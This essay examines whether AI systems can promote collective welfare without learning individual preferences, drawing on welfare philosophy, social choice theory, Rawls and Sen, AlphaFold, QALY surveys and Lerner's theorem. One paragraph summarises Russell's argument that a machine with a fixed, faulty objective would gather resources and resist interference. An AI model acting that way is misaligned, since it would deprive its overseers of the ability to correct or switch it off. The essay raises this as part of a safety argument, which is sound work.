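# Whether AI systems can pursue collective welfare without learning individual preferences

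## The question and the ideas it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly take part in decisions that affect many people, such as which medicines to develop, how to run a bus network, and where to spend a public budget. Collective welfare is how well life goes for everyone a decision affects, combined by some stated rule. Researchers who want AI to be beneficial often assume that a system must learn what people want before it can help them. Learning this is expensive and intrusive, and in some cases it looks unnecessary. The question is when a system can raise collective welfare without learning individual preferences.

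A vaccine programme can do a great deal of good without learning what each patient prefers. The clinic records a patient's age, allergies and earlier doses, but not whether she would rather spend her healthy years raising children or restoring motorcycles, and the vaccine protects her equally well either way. It is a generic benefit, meaning one that reaches many people in the same form without being fitted to their preferences. A preference here is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, whether or not the outcome is good for that person. But a system that plans a town's public spending might have enough money for only one of a library, a swimming pool or a late bus service. Residents value the three differently, and facts about engineering and cost don't settle which to build. If the system doesn't know what residents value, it can only guess or build what somebody else thinks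 they should have.

The contrast is a little too simple. A vaccine programme still assumes that people would rather be well than ill, and some people refuse vaccines. Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, doubts that an AI system could serve "humans in general", since interests conflict even within one household that includes an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's. A reader replied that some improvements to the world would please almost everyone, such as saving a person dying of cancer, which surely one should do. Miller answered that billions of people think mortality is natural and good, and might regard an AI that invented regenerative medicine as evil. He cites no survey to support that number, and many people who accept death in the abstract still seek cancer treatment. But he is right that any claim that a change would please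 almost everyone has to be checked case by case.

### Three accounts of welfare

Whether the town's planner can work without learning individual preferences depends first on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* follows the standard division of theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

For hedonists, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured an experience by its duration and intensity. On this view, a preference is only evidence of what a person will enjoy, so a system could in principle ignore preferences and work from the causes of pleasure and pain, for example by curing toothache or keeping lorries off residential streets at night. It would still need some facts about individuals, because one resident loves swimming and another dreads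 it. The familiar objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give you whatever experiences you thought most valuable, without your knowing you were plugged into it. If plugging in would be a mistake, a system that maximised pleasure would go wrong even with perfect measurements. Hedonists can reply that hedonism itself explains why this common-sense intuition is useful, and the encyclopedia's entry warns against dismissing them quickly.

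Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. They owe much of their present standing to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and even harder to compare between people, but could observe choices. Economists could use these choices to build utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much it is worth to the person. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, a system can promote welfare only by serving preferences, and doing so "without learning preferences" can only mean serving them without finding out what they are. A system could do this by promoting good health, which helps with most of what anybody might want.

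Desire theorists also disagree about which desires count. If only present desires counted, an adolescent enraged at his mother would be best off harming himself to spite her. Counting desires over a whole life avoids that result but faces Derek Parfit's case of a free drug that gives no pleasure and creates a fierce craving every morning, which the drug then satisfies. Adding up satisfied desires would imply that the addiction makes the person better off, so some theorists give priority to desires about the shape of one's life. But a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood, with no conception of work as a cook or a gardener, may want a life that isn't the best one for him, so some theorists turn to the desires he would have with full information. Each of these revisions makes welfare harder to infer from behaviour. A system that observes people's choices learns most directly about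 their present desires, and the version of the theory that counts only those is the one philosophers have the most reason to reject.

On an objective-list theory, certain things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A system could promote these goods without consulting anyone. On this account the town budget resembles the vaccine programme more closely, since a library supplies knowledge and a late bus lets people visit their friends. But the list alone does not determine how to weigh knowledge against friendship. Critics also call the view elitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. This makes individual attitudes relevant again, as does including autonomy on the list, which some theorists do.

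### What a system might know

"Learning preferences" can refer to learning several kinds of information. Individual-level knowledge is about an identified person, for example that the nurse at number 12 would take the late bus four nights a week. Population-level knowledge is about averages and distributions, for example that 40 per cent of households rank the bus first, without identifying those households. Structural knowledge is about what people are able to do and what follows from it, not which outcomes they want. An example is that the hospital's night cleaners can only get home on foot.

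The vaccine programme relies on structural knowledge and one very safe assumption about the population. The budget requires more information, though perhaps less than it seems, because all residents share whichever project the town builds. Under a rule that treats everyone alike, a full distribution of how much people value each project would be enough, without names attached. Who holds which preference starts to matter when the benefits are private, as when the town has thirty allotments to hand out and must decide who gets one. A claim that some system works "without individual preferences" can therefore be quite modest, since the system may have surveyed the whole town first.

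### Value learning

Value learning is the attempt to use people's behaviour, choices or statements to infer what they want or value, so that a system can act on it. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) says that developers of most widely used AI systems assume, openly or tacitly, that a system which does what people prefer will thereby respect what they value.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the language model by trial and error to produce answers that score highly. In some variants, another AI system compares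 the answers. In direct preference optimisation, developers train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

RLHF gathers information about the people who did the rating, usually pooled into a single score, and pooling can reduce welfare where people differ. The ratings also compare answers, so a rater's preference for one paragraph over another is not direct evidence of whether she would rather have a library or a bus. Li also questions inferring welfare from preferences, because people form preferences from misinformation or adapt them to hardship, and often act against the preferences they state. In two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019), which Li cites, about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

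Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues take a different approach. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) outlines a game played by a human and a robot, first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and now usually called an assistance game. The human knows the value function, which gives the worth of each outcome, and usually acts on it. The robot's task is to maximise the same function, but it starts with only a probability distribution over possible functions, which it revises as it observes the human. The human may therefore act partly to teach the robot.

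A robot that is uncertain about what a person wants can have a reason to ask before acting. Suppose it can book a resident either a swim or an afternoon at the library. It assigns probability 0.6 to the swim being worth 10 to her and the library nothing, and 0.4 to the reverse. Booking the swim immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking first and then booking her choice is worth 10 minus the nuisance of the question, so asking is better whenever the nuisance is less than 4. This explains the incentive to ask questions first, which Russell lists among the properties of optimal play.

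By the same arithmetic, a question is worth nothing if one action is best under every hypothesis the robot takes seriously, because no answer could change its choice. A vaccine comes close to meeting that condition for most people, while the town budget clearly does not meet it. An intermediate case is a system that can gather no more evidence. By its own estimate, it does best to act on the average over its hypotheses, and if those hypotheses come from a good survey, that average is population-level knowledge.

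Russell's case for building AI this way begins with what he calls the standard model, in which designers write down an objective and the machine optimises it. This works for chess, but outside such settings people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine with a fixed and faulty objective would have reason to gather resources and resist interference, since both help it achieve that objective. Russell proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In his group's models, under certain assumptions, such a machine never loses in expectation by leaving a person able to switch it off, because the person's decision to switch it off is evidence that it was about to do something unwanted.

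So for Russell, learning preferences matters for safety as well as accuracy, which counts against some possible substitutes. A machine instructed to supply a fixed list of goods, for example, is a standard-model machine with the list as its objective. However, the simplest assistance game has only one human, and Russell considers it an open question how a machine should decide among many people. He names malicious preferences, the wish to have more than one's neighbours, and comparisons between people as parts of the difficulty.

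### From one person to many

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned when its goals fit those of its operator, and socially aligned when its goals fit those of society and take into account the welfare of everybody it affects. A recommendation system that raises engagement as its operator intended, but polarises the public in doing so, is directly but not socially aligned. Assessing social alignment fully would require a social welfare function, a rule that turns the welfare of all individuals into one score for the group. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, recounts that the economist Abram Bergson left the form of this function to one's own ethical judgment.

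Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, sets out two simple rules for ranking options by collective welfare. If uᵢ(x) is the utility of person i under option x, utilitarianism ranks options by the sum u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x), and maximin ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person, min uᵢ(x). If a library would give three residents utilities of 9, 9 and 1, and a bus service would give them 5, 5 and 5, utilitarianism ranks the library higher, by 19 to 15, and maximin ranks the bus service higher, by 5 to 1. However much data we collect about the residents, we cannot use it to choose between the two rules.

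Suppose, though, that the system has only rankings. A third of the town ranks library above pool above bus, a third pool above bus above library, and a third bus above library above pool. Then two thirds prefer the library to the pool, two thirds the pool to the bus, and two thirds the bus to the library, so the majority preferences form a circle. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives his five conditions on a rule that turns individual rankings into a social one. The rule must: accept any combination of individual rankings; produce a complete ranking without circles; rank x above y if everyone prefers x to y; order x and y based only on how individuals rank those two; and not let any one person's preferences always prevail. With two or more people and three or more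 options, no rule meets all five.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when utilities include strengths of preference, as long as each person's utilities are on a separate scale. Suppose one resident gains 6 if the town chooses the library over the bus service, and another loses 4. The sum favours the library. But if nothing connects the two scales, we can multiply the second resident's numbers by three and describe her preferences just as well. Her loss is then 12, and the sum favours the bus service. Sen made prominent the solution of allowing comparisons between people. The utilitarian sum requires comparing their gains and losses, while maximin requires comparing their levels of utility. Other rules give up the condition about pairs, such as the Borda count, which awards points by position in each person's ranking. Majority voting also works if everyone's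 preferences line up along one dimension, as they might over a tax rate. Baccelli grants that rules which drop the pairs condition can escape Arrow's result, but argues that they bring in comparisons between people in another way.

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that the preferences a planner adopts on society's behalf do too, and that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Although none of these assumptions involves addition, together they imply that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b. If the planner also prefers one gamble to another whenever someone does and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive. The theorem does not determine what the weights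 should be. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves W unchanged, so "count everyone equally" has no content until everyone's utilities are expressed in a common unit. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, disagrees with many other economists by holding that questions of distribution need such comparisons between people and by defending their use. A separate dispute is whether numbers derived from attitudes to gambles measure well-being at all.

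A perfect record of how every resident ranks the options would not settle the town planner's budget, and neither would a record of how strongly each resident feels, measured on that resident's own scale. Value learning is therefore not enough to achieve collective welfare, which makes the alternatives look less bad. Korinek and Balwit treat full social alignment as an ideal that nobody can attain in practice, and suggest working with a partial ordering, in which some options clearly beat others and many pairs stay unranked. A vaccine programme could well be ranked in such an ordering, while the pool and the bus might never be ranked against each other.

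### Alignment and benefit

People mean different things when they say that an AI system should be "aligned" with human values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six possible targets for alignment and finds a problem with each, at least as he first states it.

| Target | What the system does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Literal obedience: King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold |
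| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour; people choose things that hurt them, and hardship teaches them to want less |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | The system must correct what it observes; a fully informed person can still want to do harm |
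| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for me | No rule for trade-offs between people, or for whose interests count |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Which values, and who picks them |

Only the well-being target looks promising for a system that does not learn preferences. Gabriel includes health, nutrition, shelter, education and social relationships among the things that make lives go well. He thinks disagreement about such goods is relatively narrow, which considerably strengthens the case for generic benefits. But he does not settle on well-being as the target, because an act may serve the interests of a person or a society and still be impermissible, as with theft or punishing an innocent scapegoat. He would rather AI follow principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse than directly optimise interests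 or preferences.

Cullen O'Keefe uses this list to distinguish benefit from alignment in *AI Benefits Post 2*, part of a series on how AI laboratories might plan to benefit the world. O'Keefe observes that instructions, intentions and both kinds of preference concern one particular principal, whose wishes may be good or bad for everyone else. Even the well-being target, as Gabriel words it, is about what is "best for me", whereas beneficial AI should help many or all of those whose welfare counts morally. Only alignment with values would make a system beneficial by definition. O'Keefe adds that AI need not be well aligned to be beneficial, though alignment might help.

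He gives that last claim a single sentence and no argument, but it is easy to illustrate. A model that predicts which molecules will make good vaccines could save lives without representing anyone's values. The values come from the people around it, such as the health service that decides to run a vaccination programme and the patients who attend. O'Keefe told a reader that his series is perhaps mainly about very profitable systems that fall short of artificial general intelligence, and for those systems the claim is persuasive. It is much less persuasive for a system that chooses which benefits to produce, as the town's planner does, because its objective then contains somebody's ranking of library, pool and bus, whether or not anyone asked the residents. O'Keefe's own plans for spreading benefits face the same difficulty. He puts well-being first but also aims for equality, autonomy, democratic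 decision-making and modesty about predictions, and he admits in a footnote that he has not come close to working out how to balance them.

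## Goods that almost everyone can use

Good health, a reasonable income, the ability to read, and the freedom to change jobs are as useful to someone raising children as to someone restoring motorcycles. If enough goods are like this, an AI system could supply them and let people use them for whatever they value. The philosopher John Rawls built a theory of justice on such goods in 1971, so that theory is the natural place to look for an argument that we can help people without knowing their aims.

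### Primary goods

Rawls asks what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know which member of it they would turn out to be. They also do not know their own particular aims, so none of them can argue for a swimming pool because she loves swimming. That puts them in much the same position as a planner who has never met the residents. They can still ask for things that will be useful whatever they turn out to want, which Rawls calls primary goods. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) quotes Rawls's definition, "things that every rational man is presumed to want", and his list: rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

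Among these goods, Rawls puts basic liberties first, and no amount of income can make up for losing them. He accepts inequalities in the others only if they work to everyone's advantage, with priority for the worst-off. This resembles the maximin rule, except that a person counts as badly off when she holds few primary goods, whatever her utility.

Comparing people by these goods instead of by utility removes much of the information problem. Income, legal rights and school places leave records, so a system could compare two people's holdings without putting their feelings on a common scale. It also wouldn't have to pay for expensive tastes. If one resident needs champagne and caviar to be as content as her neighbour is with a sandwich and a beer, a system that equalised utility would have to provide the champagne and caviar. Rawls holds people responsible for their own ends, so under his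 approach she would get no more than her neighbour. Nobody could therefore gain by claiming to be hard to please, which is useful if a system would otherwise rely on self-reports.

The presumption behind the list can still be wrong about particular people, so generic benefits are safest when people are free to leave them unused. A monk under a vow of poverty, for example, may want no income. But he can give the money away, so the mistake does him little harm, even if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

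### Basic needs and the problem of conversion

Sen objects that the same goods benefit some people more than others. His main example is a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Suppose there is 100 to divide between them, the wizard's utility from an income of x is 2√x, and the disabled man's is √x. Giving the wizard 80 and the disabled man 20 maximises the sum of their utilities, but leaves the disabled man disadvantaged by both his disability and his lower income. Equalising their utilities would give the wizard 20 and the disabled man 80. Rawls's rule is based only on the goods, so it divides the money 50–50 regardless of the disability.

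Equalising utility would justify helping the disabled man only if he were less content than others. Sen then supposes that he is as content as anybody, because he has a cheerful temperament or has learnt to expect little. He also has as many goods as everyone else, so neither low utility nor a shortage of goods can explain why he should get help with moving around. Sen concludes that the man's claim rests on what he is able to do. He proposes that we understand needs as basic capabilities, which include being able to move about, to eat adequately, to have clothing and shelter, and to take part in the life of the community.

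This gives us a theory of basic needs as well as a criticism of Rawls. Sen also discusses a rival account by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who separates the urgency of a person's claim from how strongly she wants something. For Scanlon, the standards of well-being we actually use in moral judgments are objective, and so independent of the person's tastes. On this view, even if a resident wanted a motorcycle far more than dinner, her hunger would still be the more urgent reason to help her. Sen thinks this goes too far. He agrees that whether someone is hungry, cold or oppressed should count, but thinks her pleasures and desires can count too. A system with no data on preferences could apply Scanlon's account in full, but on Sen's it would miss part of what matters.

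In 1975, four years before Sen's lecture, Rawls defended setting such cases aside. He wrote that hard cases can "distract our moral perception" by turning our attention to people who make us feel pity and anxiety. This is reasonable as advice on where to begin a theory. But Sen answers that if we leave out disability for fear of making a mistake, we may guarantee the opposite mistake. He adds that the problem extends well beyond hard cases. People's needs vary with their health, climate, location, work, and even body size, which affects how much food and clothing they need. If a canteen served a roofer and a clerk the same lunch, it would probably be too little for one or too much for the other, though neither is disabled.

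Sen has the stronger argument here, at least where a system supplies goods directly. But it does not follow that the system has to learn preferences. The town's planner can discover that a wheelchair user can't get into the library by knowing about her wheelchair and the library's steps, without knowing whether she enjoys reading. This structural knowledge can be just as intrusive to collect as information about her tastes, since somebody has to record her disability, but it is often easier to verify.

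Sen also accuses Rawls of a kind of fetishism, because Rawls measures advantage by the goods people have instead of by what those goods do for them. *Freer than others*, in the London Review of Books, points out that the charge does not fit every primary good. Freedom is one of Rawls's primary goods, and it makes little sense to complain that freedom is only a means to freedom. The complaint is strongest for income and wealth, which an AI system could count most easily.

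The list of goods also cannot be the same everywhere. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Sen often cites Adam Smith's discussion of how a country's wealth and customs affect which goods its people regard as necessities. For example, a smartphone is a convenience in a town with a bank branch, but close to a necessity once the branch has closed. A system could learn this from facts about banks and from what most people own.

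### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, an AI system built by Google DeepMind, is probably the clearest case of AI supplying a generic benefit. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Researchers often needed a year or more of expensive experiments to find a single protein's shape. AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, DeepMind trained the model on sequence data and on structures already determined in laboratories. In 2020 the second version dominated CASP, a blind test that compares predictions with unpublished experimental structures.

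DeepMind's protein predictions are judged by how closely the predicted shape matches the real one. A protein involved in heart disease has the same shape whether a patient would rather live longer or have fewer side effects. Data about human values would not have made the predictions more accurate, so DeepMind had no reason to include a model of those values.

Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold*, DeepMind's own account of the system's first five years, count more than 3 million users in over 190 countries, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries. They say over 30 per cent of AlphaFold-related research is aimed at understanding disease better. AlphaFold helped reveal the structure of the central protein in "bad" cholesterol, which pharmaceutical researchers can use to design heart drugs, and biologists have used AlphaFold to study an immune protein in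 honeybees. Researchers have also used it in work towards a malaria vaccine and hardier crops, according to Scientific American. By September 2026, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered more than 260 million predictions for free.

These figures count scientists and structures, which are still a long way from better lives. Hassabis and colleagues also quote an independent analysis, Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science* (2025), which suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40 per cent more novel experimental protein structures, and that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2 as typical work in structural biology. This is better evidence than a count of users, but it is still evidence about science. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Google DeepMind desfaz equipe premiada com Nobel para reforçar aposta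 em IA* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US drug regulator cleared the first compound from Isomorphic Labs, which Google's owner, Alphabet, set up to turn AlphaFold into drugs, for human trials. At that stage nobody knows whether a compound will help patients.

Sen's point about conversion also applies here. A predicted structure is worth more to a laboratory that has the staff and equipment to follow it up, and a drug is worth nothing to a patient who can't get it. Free access addresses only one of these obstacles.

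### Who chose the benefit

AlphaFold does not show that AI systems in general could pursue collective welfare without learning what anyone prefers, because people chose its goal and decided how to share it. DeepMind's researchers decided to work on protein folding. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Scientific American that they chose a problem where they could clearly show whether they had succeeded. That is a good reason to pick a research problem, but it is not a judgment that protein folding mattered most to humanity. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, decided to make AlphaFold widely available for free, which reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought in little direct revenue.

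More people then chose how to use AlphaFold. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI have gathered predictions into collections on viruses with pandemic potential, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, neglected tropical diseases, and organisms that the World Health Organization treats as priorities, and scientists decided to work on malaria. AlphaFold could have predicted the structures of proteins relevant to a wrinkle cream just as well, and a prediction about a virus is equally accurate for somebody who wants to make the virus more dangerous. Researchers, curators and executives supplied the information about what people value throughout.

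This division of labour is a good way to produce generic benefits, but it depends on people continuing to make those choices. The arrangement at DeepMind is already changing. The company has broken up the AlphaFold team, and Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research there, has said that its strategy has evolved. According to Exame, DeepMind is moving away from organising scientists around a single problem and towards systems based on Gemini, Google's language model, that assist researchers and might eventually automate steps of the scientific method. If those steps came to include choosing the research question, the system would need some basis for prioritising research on malaria over research on wrinkles.

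Gabriel makes a related argument about methods that learn values from data. Even if designers don't write down moral principles, someone has to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from and whether to leave out people who behave badly. A list of generic goods has the same limitation, since someone has to write it. Gabriel allows for a minimal kind of alignment, which ties a system to some plausible scheme of human value and avoids unsafe outcomes. A list of primary goods could serve as such a scheme, but he notes that a system could be safe and reliable in this sense and still be far from doing what is best.

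### Listing goods and ranking them

Suppose a health authority can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. One gives 100 people an extra year of healthy life. The other relieves 100 people of a painful bowel condition for five years. Long life and freedom from pain would both appear on any sensible list of generic goods, so the authority can't use such a list to decide which programme to fund.

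Health economists compare such programmes using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies each year of life by a number between 0 (death) and 1 (perfect health). If a year with the bowel condition has quality q, curing it adds 1 − q QALYs per year. The relief programme is then worth 100 × 5 × (1 − q) = 500(1 − q) QALYs, and the life-extending programme is worth 100. Relief is the better choice only if q is below 0.8.

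Medical knowledge alone does not give us the value of q. Sommers, Beard and colleagues, in *Decision Analysis Using Individual Patient Preferences to Determine Optimal Treatment*, surveyed men with untreated prostate cancer that had not spread. Each man imagined having ten years to live with a given condition and said how many of those years he would give up to be rid of it. A man who would give up a year and a half rates the quality of life with the condition at (10 − 1.5)/10 = 0.85. Across the 156 usable sets of answers, the average for bowel problems such as diarrhoea and rectal pain was 0.859, with a tenth percentile of 0.5 and a ninetieth percentile of 1.0.

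At the average value, the relief programme is worth about 70 QALYs, so the authority should extend lives instead. At the tenth percentile, it is worth 250 QALYs, two and a half times as much as the alternative. At the ninetieth percentile, it is worth nothing, because a man who gives that answer would not give up any of his life for relief. Of the 156 men, 26 would not have given up any time to avoid any of the conditions, including metastatic cancer.

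As with the town's budget, the answers can be anonymous. If the authority has decided to maximise total QALYs, the average from a good survey is enough. In making that decision, though, the authority has already adopted a convention for comparing benefits between people, because the QALY scale treats a year of perfect health as worth the same to everybody. Separate utility scales leave those comparisons open.

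In some cases the authority wouldn't need the survey. If the second programme brought relief for only one year, it would be worth 100(1 − q), which can't exceed 100 for any q between 0 and 1. The life-extending programme would be at least as good whatever people thought of bowel pain (unless some regarded the condition as worse than death, which this scale doesn't allow for). A system can therefore rank generic benefits without preference data when one is large enough to rank first on every reasonable set of weights. Sen similarly says of indexes of basic capabilities that we can rank some bundles where people's preferences broadly agree, but for the rest we have to rely on conventions about relative importance, which differ between societies.

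### What uniform provision costs

Economists have tried to measure how much people lose when somebody else chooses what they get. *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (Waldfogel, 1993) starts from the standard theory of consumer choice. A person who receives $50 in cash can buy a $50 jumper or anything else at that price. If she knows what is available, a $50 jumper given as a gift can at best match what she would have chosen. If she values the jumper at only $35, the gift has wasted $15, which economists call a deadweight loss.

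Waldfogel surveyed economics students at Yale in January 1993 about their holiday gifts, and 86 replied. On average, they estimated that friends and family had spent $438 on their gifts, but they would have paid only $313 for them. In March he asked students about individual gifts, including how much cash would be as good as each one. In the 58 usable responses, estimated spending averaged $509 and value averaged $462. People generally demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so he treats the two surveys as bounds and concludes that gift-giving destroys between a tenth and a third of the value of gifts.

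The second survey also shows how the loss varies with the giver.

| Giver | Non-cash gifts in the survey | Average value as a share of price | Share of all gifts given as cash or gift certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparents | 15 | 62.9% | 42.3% |
| Aunts and uncles | 24 | 64.4% | 14.3% |
| Siblings | 49 | 86.2% | 5.8% |
| Parents | 113 | 86.5% | 9.6% |
| Partners | 8 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Friends | 31 | 98.8% | 6.1% |

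Givers who are socially closer to the recipient waste less, as we would expect if they know more about her preferences. Grandparents, whose gifts lose the most value, are also the most likely to give cash. An AI system that chose consumer goods for strangers would presumably waste at least as much value as an uncle does. But the samples are small, and two gifts that recipients valued at more than three times their price distort the figures for friends. The students also came from rich families, and Waldfogel told them to ignore sentimental value. Above all, tastes in Christmas presents differ a great deal, so we can't apply these percentages to clean water or vaccines.

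The theory has an exception that matters for AI. A recipient who doesn't know what is available may get something worth more to her than its price, because she would never have found it herself. Scientific discoveries are often like this. Hardly anyone would have spent a share of their own money on predicted protein structures in 2018, and giving people the same total amount in cash would not have produced any. AlphaFold should be compared with other research that DeepMind could have done, and nobody surveyed the public about that choice.

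Government aid in kind is closer to what a benevolent AI system might provide. In theory, giving people food wastes nothing if they would have bought at least that much food anyway, because they can spend the money they save on something else. Waldfogel reports 1977 estimates by Smolensky and colleagues that fit this pattern. The researchers found no loss from food stamps or rent supplements in the United States, and losses of 9 to 39 per cent from public housing and the health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid. If people substitute more readily between goods than the researchers assumed, the losses fall to between 5 and 24 per cent.

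Smolensky and colleagues calculated these losses from demand data, not by comparing people who received cash with similar people who received goods, and their results depend heavily on the assumption about substitution. The measure also ignores any paternalist aim a government may have in giving food instead of money. The pattern is still a useful guide. Before supplying a good, a system can check whether nearly everybody already buys more of it than the system plans to give them. This check requires knowledge of spending across the population, but not of what each household wants.

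Medical treatment is harder to supply uniformly because each patient receives their own. Suppose 60 out of 100 patients value surgery at 10 and radiotherapy at 8, while the other 40 value surgery at 5 and radiotherapy at 9. Giving everyone surgery yields an average of 8.0 and giving everyone radiotherapy yields 8.4, so radiotherapy is the best uniform policy, even though most patients would do better with surgery. Giving each patient the treatment they value more raises the average to 9.6. The difference of 1.2 is the expected value of individualised care, which *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care* explains as what patients lose when doctors choose the treatment with the best expected outcome for the population instead of the individual.

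Sommers and colleagues used their survey to estimate this kind of loss for prostate cancer. Their model compared surgery, external radiation, radioactive implants and watchful waiting, and combined published risks with each man's answers. For 30 per cent of the men, the best treatment differed from the one that would be best for someone with the same clinical features and average preferences. Those men would lose 0.13 QALYs each on average, or about a month and a half of perfect health, if their treatment were chosen using average preferences. Averaged over the whole sample, the loss is about 0.04 QALYs, or roughly two weeks.

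Preferences were critical for low-risk tumours and for men aged 75 or over, but in younger men with more aggressive tumours, surgery and external radiation were better than the other two options under every set of preferences in the sample. A 60-year-old with a high-risk tumour and average preferences could expect 9.6 QALYs from surgery and 9.9 from external radiation, against 7.5 from either of the others. For such a man, a system that knew only his age and test results could safely rule out half the treatments. The "average" policy relies on a survey of what patients want, so a system that guessed the average would probably do worse.

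*Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care* (Basu and Meltzer, 2007) estimates the dollar value of solving the same problem for 65-year-old prostate cancer patients in the United States. Finding the treatment that is most cost-effective on average would be worth about $0.7 million a year, while finding the most cost-effective treatment for each patient would be worth about $70 million. In this example, almost all the value of better information comes from knowledge about individuals.

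That ratio does not generalise to everything an AI system might do. Several treatments for prostate cancer achieve similar survival with different side effects, so preferences matter more than usual. The $70 million is also the potential value of giving doctors information about patients' preferences. Many doctors already ask their patients what matters to them, so an AI system that asked the same questions would add only the part of that value that doctors miss.

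Basu and Meltzer also found that the gain almost disappears when people choose treatments without considering relative costs, as can happen under insurance. A plausible explanation is that patients then choose expensive treatments for small advantages, and everyone else in the insurance scheme pays. An AI system that learned each patient's wishes perfectly and acted on them without regard to cost could therefore add very little to collective welfare.

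## Dividing benefits without knowing who values what

A doctor who doesn't know a patient's wishes may choose the wrong kind of treatment. Money avoids this problem because almost everyone can use more of it. But people differ in how much they gain from a given sum, and a system distributing money may have no idea who would gain most. In the 1940s the economist Abba Lerner argued for dividing money equally in such cases.

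### Lerner's theorem

Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, generalised Lerner's result. Stewart (2021), in *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity*, sets out the four assumptions of Sen's version:

- The planner has a fixed total to divide.
- Each person's utility is a concave function of her income, which means that an extra unit never adds more to her utility than the unit before it.
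- Social welfare never falls when somebody's utility rises, stays the same when two people trade utility levels, and is itself concave. The utilitarian sum meets this condition, and so does maximin.
- The planner knows which utility functions exist in the group but not who has which, and it treats every way of matching functions to people as equally likely.

Under these assumptions, no division gives higher expected social welfare than an equal one. "Expected" here means averaged over all the possible matchings.

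Sen's pleasure-wizard and disabled man, with utilities of 2√y and √y, illustrate the theorem. A planner maximising the sum would again split 100 units 80–20 in the wizard's favour if it knew who was who, for a total of 2√80 + √20 ≈ 22.4. If it had to guess, half the time it would give the wizard only 20 units, for a total of 2√20 + √80 ≈ 17.9. Guessing therefore averages 20.1, while equal shares always give 2√50 + √50 ≈ 21.2. Without knowing who is who, the planner falls about 5 per cent short of the best possible total if it divides equally, and 10 per cent short on average if it guesses.

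The proof extends this comparison to any number of people. We start with any unequal division and average each person's share over all the ways the shares could be assigned to the holders of the different utility functions. In the example, the wizard gets either 80 or 20, so his average share is 50. In a larger group, each holder's average is likewise an equal share of the total. Because individual utility and social welfare are both concave, equal division produces at least as much welfare as the average across those assignments. Equal shares are therefore at least as good in expectation as any unequal division.

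The welfare lost through ignorance depends on how much people differ. If the wizard's utility were 10√y, equal shares would produce about 23 per cent less welfare than the informed optimum. In the original example, weak evidence about which man is the wizard hardly helps. A planner that was 60 per cent sure it had identified him should give that man about 57 units and the other 43, which would raise expected welfare by only 0.05.

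A fixed total is a natural assumption for a stock of vaccine doses but less so for income, because people may earn less if they know that everyone will end up with the same amount. If the promise of equal shares shrank the total from 100 to below 90, a blind 80–20 split of the original 100 would do better.

### Objections to the theorem

Milton Friedman criticised Lerner's argument in 1947. According to Stewart, Sen's version answers some of the objections because it doesn't require social welfare to be a sum of utilities. But anyone who values equality for its own sake should be uneasy about the argument. A planner that maximises the sum of utilities divides money equally only because it doesn't know who would gain more from it. Once it had identified the wizard, it would give him four times as much as the disabled man. An AI system that maximised the sum would therefore become less egalitarian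 as it got better at predicting what people gain from money.

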